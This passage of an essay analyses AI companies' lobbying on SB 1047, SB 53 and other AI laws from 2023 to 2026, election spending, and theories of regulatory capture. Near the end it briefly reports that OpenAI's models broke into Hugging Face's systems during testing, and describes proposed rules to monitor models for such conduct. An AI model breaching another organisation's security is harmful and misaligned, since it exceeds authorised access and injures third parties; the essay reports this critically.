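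Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported more specific objections from Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman. He shared the aim of safe development but objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to duties he considered unrealistic for companies that release open models. Both Google and Meta had promised in Seoul to write standards of their own, which makes Meta's objection about missing standards the weaker of the two.

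Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, had made no such promises. On 2 August, a16z (2024) told Wiener that the bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil", because existing laws already banned bioweapons and large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker, while SB 1047 was about whether a developer had taken care not to help one.

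Musk supported the bill, though he described the decision as a tough call. xAI would have had to comply with it, so his support was more than a way to burden rivals. He later said xAI had no safety department, which seems at odds with supporting a bill that would have required each developer to put senior staff in charge of compliance.

### Two former employees answer OpenAI

The day after OpenAI's letter, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. Both had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's lobbying. Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, they wrote, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They pointed out that OpenAI had already promised most of what the bill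 required, and that it had once warned it might leave Europe over the AI Act but had stayed. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had named its concerns, asked for changes and then judged the result beneficial. Saunders and Kokotajlo disliked some of those changes.

OpenAI told Business Insider that it strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter. Kwon didn't explain in that letter why OpenAI's voluntary promises should not become binding in California while Congress did nothing, so the reply left Saunders and Kokotajlo's best point unanswered. Their suggestion that OpenAI was acting in bad faith was weaker, because many companies sincerely dislike having 50 sets of state rules.

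They also overestimated what the bill would have done about OpenAI's past conduct. In 2022, Microsoft tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. But GPT-4 was below SB 1047's threshold, according to Wiener, and the bill's whistleblower rules applied only to developers of covered models.

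Employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta signed a letter supporting the bill their employers were fighting, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*.

### Prison, kill switches and other disputed claims

Opponents made several claims about the bill that its text does not support. Some came from Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, in a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Others came from a16z, or from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, in her letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener also made a mistake.

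| Claim | Who made it | What the bill provided |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Y Combinator | Before August, jail only for knowingly lying to the state; afterwards, no criminal penalties |
| Developers would need a "kill switch" even for models they had given away | a16z | In the final text, only for models they controlled |
| Anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law | a16z | The developer's duties fell on whoever trained the model, or spent over $10 million fine-tuning it |
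| Rivals could obtain secrets through public records requests | a16z | The final text exempted the full protocols and audit reports |
| Developers would have to follow guidance that did not exist yet | Lofgren | They had to "consider" it |
| The state could sue only after a catastrophe | Wiener | It could also sue over an imminent threat, or seek a court order before any harm |

The claim about jail was the most alarming and the least accurate. The early bill required a senior officer to certify the model's risks under penalty of perjury, which means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Even a16z conceded in its August letter that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but it argued that officers would have to swear to vague predictions and might face charges for leaving out an unlikely disaster. A critic named Lengerich made the same point to Bloomberg Law in *AI Startups Push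 to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, saying that perjury made sense for statements about the past but not for forecasts of risk. This worry about the drafting was reasonable, and the legislature removed the clause.

The kill switch claim also had some basis at first. As a16z read the July text, the limit to models "controlled by a developer" applied only to modified copies, not to the originals. Wiener said he had never intended this, and the final text applies the limit to both.

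Each side was partly right about whether companies would leave. Wiener said that moving away would achieve nothing because the bill covered anyone doing business in California. The bill's definition of a developer doesn't mention California, as a16z complained, so a court might have had to decide how far the law reached. But the lawmakers' better example was Meta's decision that summer to withhold some models from Europe, which showed that a company can stay in a place and still refuse to release a product there.

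### Objections from outside the big developers

The most serious objection concerned open models. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause critical harm, unless the person altering them spent enough to count as a developer too. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer can't take it back. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported the fear that this liability would discourage Meta from releasing models that many start-ups depended on because they could not afford to train their own. Training Meta's largest model at the time had taken over 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so a successor that took a few times as many would have been covered.

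Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all support open software, raised this in a letter to Wiener dated 8 August. They said they shared the goal of responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. Mozilla and EleutherAI are non-profits, and neither was about to train a $100 million model. Hugging Face makes its money from hosting open models.

A supporter of the bill could answer that it should be hard to give away a model that can help someone kill thousands of people, because nobody can undo the release. That answer depends on how dangerous the models were. Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended watching for signs of danger. People can honestly disagree, as the two sides did, about the evidence and about who should bear the risk of being wrong.

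Lofgren also thought the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and relied on tests that were too immature. Stephen Casper's team set her words on "hypothetical risks" beside old statements about tobacco and climate, but left out that she supported the bill's whistleblower rules and its proposed public computing cluster for researchers. An industry bent on secrecy would not want the whistleblower rules. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener called several of her claims inaccurate. After the August amendments, Lofgren and her colleagues wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the bill had improved but still had "substantial problems", in another letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). By then, eight members of Congress had urged a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had called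 the measure "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Fortune (2024) reported.

Prominent computer scientists disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year if the bill passed. Chinese developers took the lead in open models even though the bill failed, so his forecast is little help in judging what the law would have done.

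### The votes and the veto

The state Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopaedia entry on the bill. Press accounts differ because Ghaffary (2024) reported an early Assembly count of 41 to 9. Wiener weakened the bill over the summer, but opposition in the Senate still grew from one vote to nine.

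Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous (Newsom 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model for risky purposes or important decisions, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

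TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported Wiener's complaint that Newsom faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. The two criticisms are compatible if one thinks a law should regulate models by their use rather than their size. Newsom was also right that the $100 million minimum would exclude dangerous models that cost less to train. But a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same one can write a school essay or help with a cyberattack, which is why the bill required tests before release.

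### How far the campaign resembled the oil industry's

Eight trade associations and advocacy groups came closest to oil-style denial. In a joint letter to Newsom in August, they called the harms that the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" (NetChoice, 2024). They also quoted research concluding that language models can't acquire new skills on their own and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". This had little to do with SB 1047, which was largely about misuse, such as a terrorist getting instructions from a model, and a model could provide those without learning anything by itself. Google and Meta belonged to NetChoice, and oil companies had also left much of their public doubt to a lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition. But no document shows that Google or Meta asked for the letter's wording. Nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties either, so "theoretical" was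 more defensible in 2024 than "uncertain" was for global warming in 1998.

The developers themselves did not make this argument. Kwon acknowledged "AI risks", Sherman said Meta shared the bill's goals, and Amodei called the danger real and serious. The campaign against the bill looks more like the oil industry's in how it described the effects of regulation. The American Petroleum Institute paid for inflated estimates of what climate policy would cost, and Y Combinator told founders that they might go to jail under the bill.

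What the companies offered in place of the bill partly shows whether they obstructed it or merely disagreed with it. Anthropic supplied a detailed list of amendments and shifted its position when it got many of them. OpenAI proposed no amendments in its letter, and the federal bills it praised imposed no duties on developers. In July Wiener was still waiting for detailed proposals from Y Combinator and a16z. The charge of obstruction is therefore reasonable against OpenAI and a16z, but hard to sustain against Anthropic. The companies' opposition may have delayed and weakened regulation. California's next law on the subject, SB 53, took effect a year after SB 1047 would have and requires no annual outside audits.

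It is less clear that the companies' arguments persuaded Newsom. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, a view close to what NetChoice had told him. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His wording was closer to that of Lofgren, who had written that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The same phrase appears in his veto message.

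## The wider lobbying record from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Google and Meta's response to SB 1047 was fairly typical of how they treated binding AI laws until the end of 2025. They endorsed regulation in general but opposed most of the specific laws that would have covered them, or asked for exemptions. Anthropic moved from lukewarm approval of SB 1047 to open support for its successor, SB 53. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was also asking for stricter rules, although its president had helped fund a campaign against a politician who had written such rules.

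### Positions on the main laws

| Developer | Supported | Opposed or tried to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025), New York's final RAISE Act (2025), Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Strict duties for general-purpose models in the draft EU AI Act (2022), state AI laws in general (2025), California's SB 53 (2025) |
| Anthropic | The EU code, SB 53, the final RAISE Act | A ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) |
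| Google | The EU code, with reservations | The same duties in the draft EU AI Act, state laws on frontier models (2025) |
| Meta | SB 53, once it was law | The EU code, SB 53 before it passed, state AI laws in general (2025) |
| xAI | The safety chapter of the EU code | The rest of the code |

In June 2023, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI said officials had asked for its comments. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in risky ways. The high-risk label would have brought strict duties on testing and human oversight. Google and Microsoft had also argued that those duties should fall on the companies that use a model in risky ways. The European Parliament's 2023 draft did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves.

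The story looked bad because Sam Altman had called regulation essential a month earlier, but the paper predated ChatGPT and concerned a much weaker model. Gavin Newsom also gave a reason similar to the paper's when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that laws should consider how people use a model.

The 2025 campaign to block state AI laws is stronger evidence of obstruction. In March OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt it. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then proposed cutting the ban to five years and exempting some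 laws, such as those protecting children and artists. J.B. Branch, a spokesman for the advocacy group Public Citizen, replied in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new wording "fixes nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

A second attempt to ban state AI laws failed in December 2025. President Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. NOTUS attributes both defeats to opposition in both parties and calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. That description was fair in 2025, because the ban would not have replaced state safety rules with federal ones.

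Dario Amodei argued against the ban in *The New York Times*, calling it too blunt. He wrote that a federal transparency standard could eventually replace state laws, so he did not object to preemption itself. By November 2026 he wanted a federal law that let states go further.

California's state Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). He argued that only national bodies had the secret information and expertise for the most advanced tests, and that conflicting state rules would help Chinese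 rivals.

The point about expertise is reasonable, but SB 53 mainly required companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents, which requires no secret information. OpenAI had already made a federal agreement and said it would sign the EU code, so the exemption would have covered it immediately. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that some California bills might unconstitutionally interfere with interstate trade. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, Wiener, who wrote SB 53, answers that states have to act because he does not trust the federal government to pass meaningful safety rules.

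Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in October 2025 that the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "has supported" the law. That is misleading, because OpenAI asked for a way around the state's rules in its letter to Newsom. Still, it is a little strong to say that OpenAI opposed SB 53, since it did not name the bill or ask for a veto in the letter.

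New York's RAISE Act shows how a company can fight a bill and later truthfully say it supports the law. In June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had taken no position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting duties and reduce the penalties, which brought the act closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

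In July 2026 OpenAI also praised the Illinois law for requiring independent audits. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, uses the term "reverse federalism" for states copying one another until they have created a national standard. He also warns states against "policy creep" and against carrying out highly technical reviews themselves. This suggests that OpenAI would welcome more laws like the Illinois one but would probably resist a state that went much further.

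OpenAI was less accommodating on liability, backing a state bill in April 2026 that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* explains the industry's worry that open-ended liability could slow the development of advanced systems. But a developer that warns of catastrophe while seeking protection from liability for it invites comparison with the oil companies. Amodei's proposed law, by contrast, would keep companies liable for carelessness.

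### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, which is little by Washington's standards. Its larger competitors spend far more. According to Tech Newsday, which cites the campaign group Issue One, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $67 million a year. Fossil fuel interests spent an average of about $118 million a year between 2000 and 2016, if Supran's total is right. The comparison is rough because the four companies also lobby on privacy, competition and taxes, while the fossil fuel figure covers a whole industry in years when a dollar bought more.

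Election spending was new for AI companies. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Known funders | Money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president), Andreessen Horowitz and others | Over $140 million raised by April 2026, by its own count | Lighter regulation under one national framework |
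| Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs | Anthropic ($20 million), undisclosed donors ($30 million) | At least $50 million raised by June 2026 | AI safety rules, and no preemption without federal safeguards |
| Four super PACs for state races | Meta | $65 million | Candidates of both parties who favour AI |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | $10 million | Candidates for California's legislature |

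Leading the Future's total comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network announced that figure itself, and it includes affiliates. In June, WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported a lower figure of more than $75 million. The money came from Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, and from the company's investors. OpenAI itself did not give, so it can say that the campaign does not represent its views. Voters and legislators may reasonably doubt that the company and its president want very different laws.

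Public First Action is led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) calls it the largest of the groups that favour regulation. The group wants AI companies to be more open, but it has not disclosed the sources of much of its own money, a sum that the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* puts at $30 million. Most of Meta's $65 million, which The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers* also reports, was unspent in June, when the tracker had found only $1.9 million in expenditures.

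The two networks fought over the same candidate only once in the first half of the year, in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version, according to a news report that Rep. Lieu's office reprinted. The group supported the weaker act that became law. Public First's Democratic arm had spent $10.8 million supporting Bores by the eve of the vote, according to the tracker. He lost narrowly to another Democratic legislator, Micah Lasher.

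Fortune (2026) described the result as part of a national pattern, counting 35 elections in which AI companies had spent millions and got very little in return. Adam Kovacevich, head of a technology industry group, told the magazine that New York's race was exceptional and that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure. By then, groups that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups that favoured lighter regulation.

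Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries, though it still had $31.5 million at the end of June after passing $20 million to its affiliates, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. According to the figures he found in election filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and its network still held $34 million. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Nobody has proved that allegation, and the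 group did not answer Sledge's questions.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the 2026 midterms had lost. Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won control of Congress, and many of those Republicans might have lost regardless of what AI groups did. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also points to voters' anger over data centres, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

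Most of the $250 million that crypto and AI groups spent on the midterms came from the cryptocurrency industry, so headlines about a $250 million defeat can mislead. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, by the journalist Molly White (2026), counts twelve competitive races with results by 4 November. The side that crypto and AI groups backed had lost nine of them, with $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), puts crypto's own spending at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Crypto groups spent $58.6 million on three races they lost. White also explains that such groups inflate their success rates by giving small sums to candidates who were certain to win. An AI group's share of winning candidates is therefore a poor measure of its influence. A better measure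 would be whether legislators now avoid writing bills like the one Bores wrote.

### Pressure on advocates and politicians

Leading the Future had planned such a deterrent. When it announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, it promised to "aggressively oppose" state politicians across the country who played "political games" with American leadership on AI, according to a news report that Encode reposted. This is ordinary if unpleasant politics, and the other side was also trying to defeat its opponents.

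A more serious allegation concerns the subpoenas, or legal demands for documents or testimony, that OpenAI sent to nonprofit groups in 2025. OpenAI issued them as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to become a more conventional company. NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits had received them. One was Encode, a small group that had helped promote SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinnertime in August with a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The demand also covered documents about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies, said OpenAI had asked for records of his group's contacts with journalists and congressional offices about OpenAI's restructuring.

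Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding such groups, and that subpoenas are routine in litigation. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

Kwon's explanation covers OpenAI's questions about Musk's money, particularly those to Encode, which had chosen to take part in the case. It does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's papers about a transparency bill with no obvious connection to its dispute with Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". Nobody has produced an internal message showing that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But whatever OpenAI intended, a group with a handful of staff must spend time and money on lawyers, and others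 may hesitate to support the next bill.

### OpenAI's change of course in August 2026

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after it announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI was the first major developer to seek changes to the law. SB 53 had not required disclosure of the attack because it did not cover incidents of this kind during testing.

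OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would close a gap, but the definition of the conduct to be monitored is narrow and closely matches the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already tightened its own monitoring after the attack, so it was partly asking the state to require what it now did. Lawmakers had only ten days left in California's legislative session to act.

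On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. One would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would regulate AI auditors. The other two covered children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what models could do.

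The most favourable reading is that OpenAI learned from its failure. Its request supports this, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for something vaguer. But the attack cannot explain the whole change, because OpenAI had praised the state laws and independent audits on 15 July, before disclosing it. In its July essay, OpenAI also told states to keep out of highly technical reviews, so the clearest change by September was its support for California's plan to approve outside assessors, though it said it would prefer the federal government to do this.

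OpenAI's request for regulation can also be read as commercially motivated. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that monitoring rules would cost smaller developers more than OpenAI, though he adds that the rules may also be necessary. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares at the time. OpenAI therefore had a reason to reassure investors, having just attacked a stranger's computers.

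The political explanation is that the companies expected to lose power in Washington. Common Dreams cites a Wall Street Journal report that technology donors who had given heavily to Trump were hurrying to give to Democrats, partly because they feared subpoenas from a Democratic Congress. This would explain the timing of a general move towards regulation, but not why OpenAI chose the rules it did.

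OpenAI's position on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, will be a better test of whether it has changed than its motives. Lehane wrote in September that states should keep acting until Congress does, and that common standards should not freeze state rules in place. He did not say whether states could go beyond a federal law. If OpenAI supports a demanding federal law that lets states go further, it will have abandoned its 2025 position, but a weak federal law that overrode SB 53 would give it much of what it wanted then.

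### The industry's letter on cyberattacks

Six days after OpenAI's request to California, more than 100 organisations published an open letter warning that they had limited time to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business signed it, along with banks, telecoms companies and security firms. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) presented the letter as a sign that the companies doubted their ability to control AI models.

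The letter's signatories asked every organisation to fix its worst security weaknesses. They asked governments to pay for cyber defence and share intelligence about threats, and frontier developers to give defenders access to their most capable models during major attacks. Sabin (2026) notes in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the signatories made no commitments of their own and set no deadlines.

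Public Citizen called this hypocrisy "equal parts staggering and disgusting". In the group's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, Branch accuses the companies of releasing dangerous systems, fighting regulation and then crying for help. The companies' letter does ask a lot of governments and hospitals, but it proposes no new legal duty for the companies that build the models. Some signatories also sell the cloud services and security tools that public money would buy.

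But Branch treats signatories with different positions on regulation as one body. His accusation fits Google fairly well, because Google had wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, but it fits Anthropic badly, which had endorsed SB 53 and given $20 million to a group fighting preemption. The letter was also about defence against attackers who might use anyone's models, including those released openly by developers abroad. A law that bound only American developers would not have protected a water company from attackers using foreign models.

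### What companies cite when they comment on rules

Companies often say that AI policy should follow the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined how much evidence companies themselves supply in the public comments that US agencies usually have to invite before they make a rule. The study collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI, excluding very short attachments and copies from mass campaigns. It used a language model to find the sources cited in each comment, then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for length, topic and repeated comments from the same organisation.

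| Who commented | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Relative to a business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Tran and colleagues find little sign in public comments that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information nobody else can match, which counts against one theory of regulatory capture. They see a conflict between their results and the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. They suggest these calls may be a way to delay regulation, but that inference goes further than the data. The business category covers companies in general, not just frontier developers, and a company may describe its own systems accurately without citing anyone. The number of sources cited also doesn't measure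 their quality.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Companies seem to leave much of the argument backed by cited sources to their trade associations, as oil companies often did.

The parallel with tobacco is weaker. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research which found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters on studies that were not peer-reviewed or had conflicts of interest. In the AI comments, 42% of the cited research had not yet been peer-reviewed, and the share did not differ reliably between businesses and other groups. Businesses did not stand out for citing themselves either. Of the 38 commenters who produced 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, however,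 64% of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Comments are also only a small part of lobbying. Tran and colleagues point out that companies have a large advantage over other groups in the media, in private lobbying and in testimony to Congress, where nobody has to list sources.

### One oil lobby and several AI camps

The large oil companies fought the Kyoto Protocol together through the Global Climate Coalition. BP left the coalition in 1997 and Shell left in 1998, but no large oil company spent tens of millions of dollars trying to elect politicians who wanted to regulate the others, as Anthropic has done in AI.

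The other developers also differ in their positions. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. Public Citizen objected in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that voluntary schemes are no substitute for law. Within weeks, OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules.

AI companies lobby differently from oil companies, and much of the difference comes from what they sell. A limit on carbon would have hurt every oil company, though not equally. AI safety laws affect developers more unevenly, because a company that sells access to its models can monitor them, while one that gives them away, as Meta has often done, cannot take them back. These differences make it hard to organise a united campaign of denial. After Anthropic endorsed SB 53, other developers could no longer plausibly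 tell Newsom that no frontier developer could work with it. But legislators also have to consider that a company may support a law partly because its competitors will find it harder to obey.

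## Whether safety rules protect the leading companies from competition

Companies sometimes want regulation because it can protect them from competition. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can forbid others to compete, which no company can do for itself. An industry has few members with a lot at stake, so it can organise to win this protection with votes and campaign money, while its millions of customers each lose too little to fight back. One of Stigler's examples was the US airline regulator, which had not let in any new major carriers since Congress created it in 1938.

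Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's theory to AI. He expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, partly because regulators lack expertise and turn to the industry for it. He would rather have courts apply general laws on fraud and negligence than have legislators write new laws for each technology. But the theory explains how an industry wins favorable rules better than how it loses them. In 1978, for example, Congress ended the airlines' protection from competition although most of the big carriers objected.

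Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, argued in 1983 that an industry is more likely to win favorable rules when another group supports them on moral grounds. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking on the Sabbath, and bootleggers liked having a day without legal competitors. Politicians could use the Baptists' arguments to justify laws that also pleased the bootleggers, and the two groups didn't have to work together. R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. That fits academics and nonprofits, who mostly don't profit from the rules they ask for. Anthropic is harder to place because it makes the same arguments as these advocates but also sells AI products.

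Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory gives no reason to think the Baptists are wrong about alcohol, though the phrase has become a way of dismissing them. The bootleggers, who support a rule because they profit from it, also need not be AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, which have their own reasons to want protective rules. For example, a bar association might ask a state to ban AI legal advice as unsafe in order to keep AI developers from competing with lawyers.

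### When a costly rule pays

A rule can cost a company money and still raise its profit. "Raising Rivals' Costs", a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains when this happens to a dominant company with many smaller competitors. The company's profit on each unit is the market price minus its average cost. If it keeps selling about the same quantity, it gains from a rule that raises the price by more than it raises the company's average cost.

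Suppose a company sells 100 million subscriptions at $20 a month, and each costs it $15 to provide. Its profit is $500 million a month. A new rule adds 50 cents to its cost per subscription but $3 to its smaller rivals'. Some rivals raise their prices, others close, and the market price rises to $21. The company now makes $5.50 on each subscription, or $550 million a month. If the price had risen by only 20 cents, its profit would have fallen to $470 million.

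A dispute in the US coal industry shows how this might work. In 1950 the large coal companies agreed to pay high wages to members of the miners' union. The large mines were mechanised and needed fewer workers per ton, so high wages hurt them less than small mines. A small mine owner later accused the large companies and the union of trying to drive companies like his out of business.

The condition is more useful than arguments about sincerity because it focuses on who pays for a rule. No developer gains much advantage from a rule that costs them all the same per customer, and the leaders are worse off under a rule that burdens only them.

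### A worked example

Many of the costs of complying with a safety law are roughly fixed, because a developer needs lawyers, testers and auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A hypothetical law could cost each company it covers $10 million a year and exempt companies with revenue below $500 million. In this example, every company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before paying for compliance.

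| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | The same share if nobody were exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Firm just above the threshold | $510 million | 2% | 2% |
| Start-up | $50 million | 0% | 20% |

Without the exemption, compliance would take the start-up's entire profit and a share of its revenue a thousand times as large as the giant's. The threshold removes that burden but reduces the profit of firms that grow just past it. A firm with revenue just under $500 million makes a profit of about $100 million. If its revenue grows to $510 million, it makes $102 million but pays $10 million for compliance, which leaves $92 million. Its profit doesn't return to $100 million until its revenue reaches $550 million.

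After crossing the threshold, a firm needs extra revenue equal to the compliance cost divided by its profit margin to recover that cost. At a 5% margin, recovering a $10 million cost would take $200 million in extra revenue. Firms do respond to such thresholds. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many firms stayed just below that size.

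This matters less for a company that is growing quickly. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, while one growing at 5% a year needs two years. Many AI start-ups also lose money and rely on investment, and their backers are unlikely to give up a chance to compete at the frontier to save $10 million.

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. SB 1047 would have based its threshold on the cost of training a model instead, so it could have covered a well-funded newcomer with no revenue.

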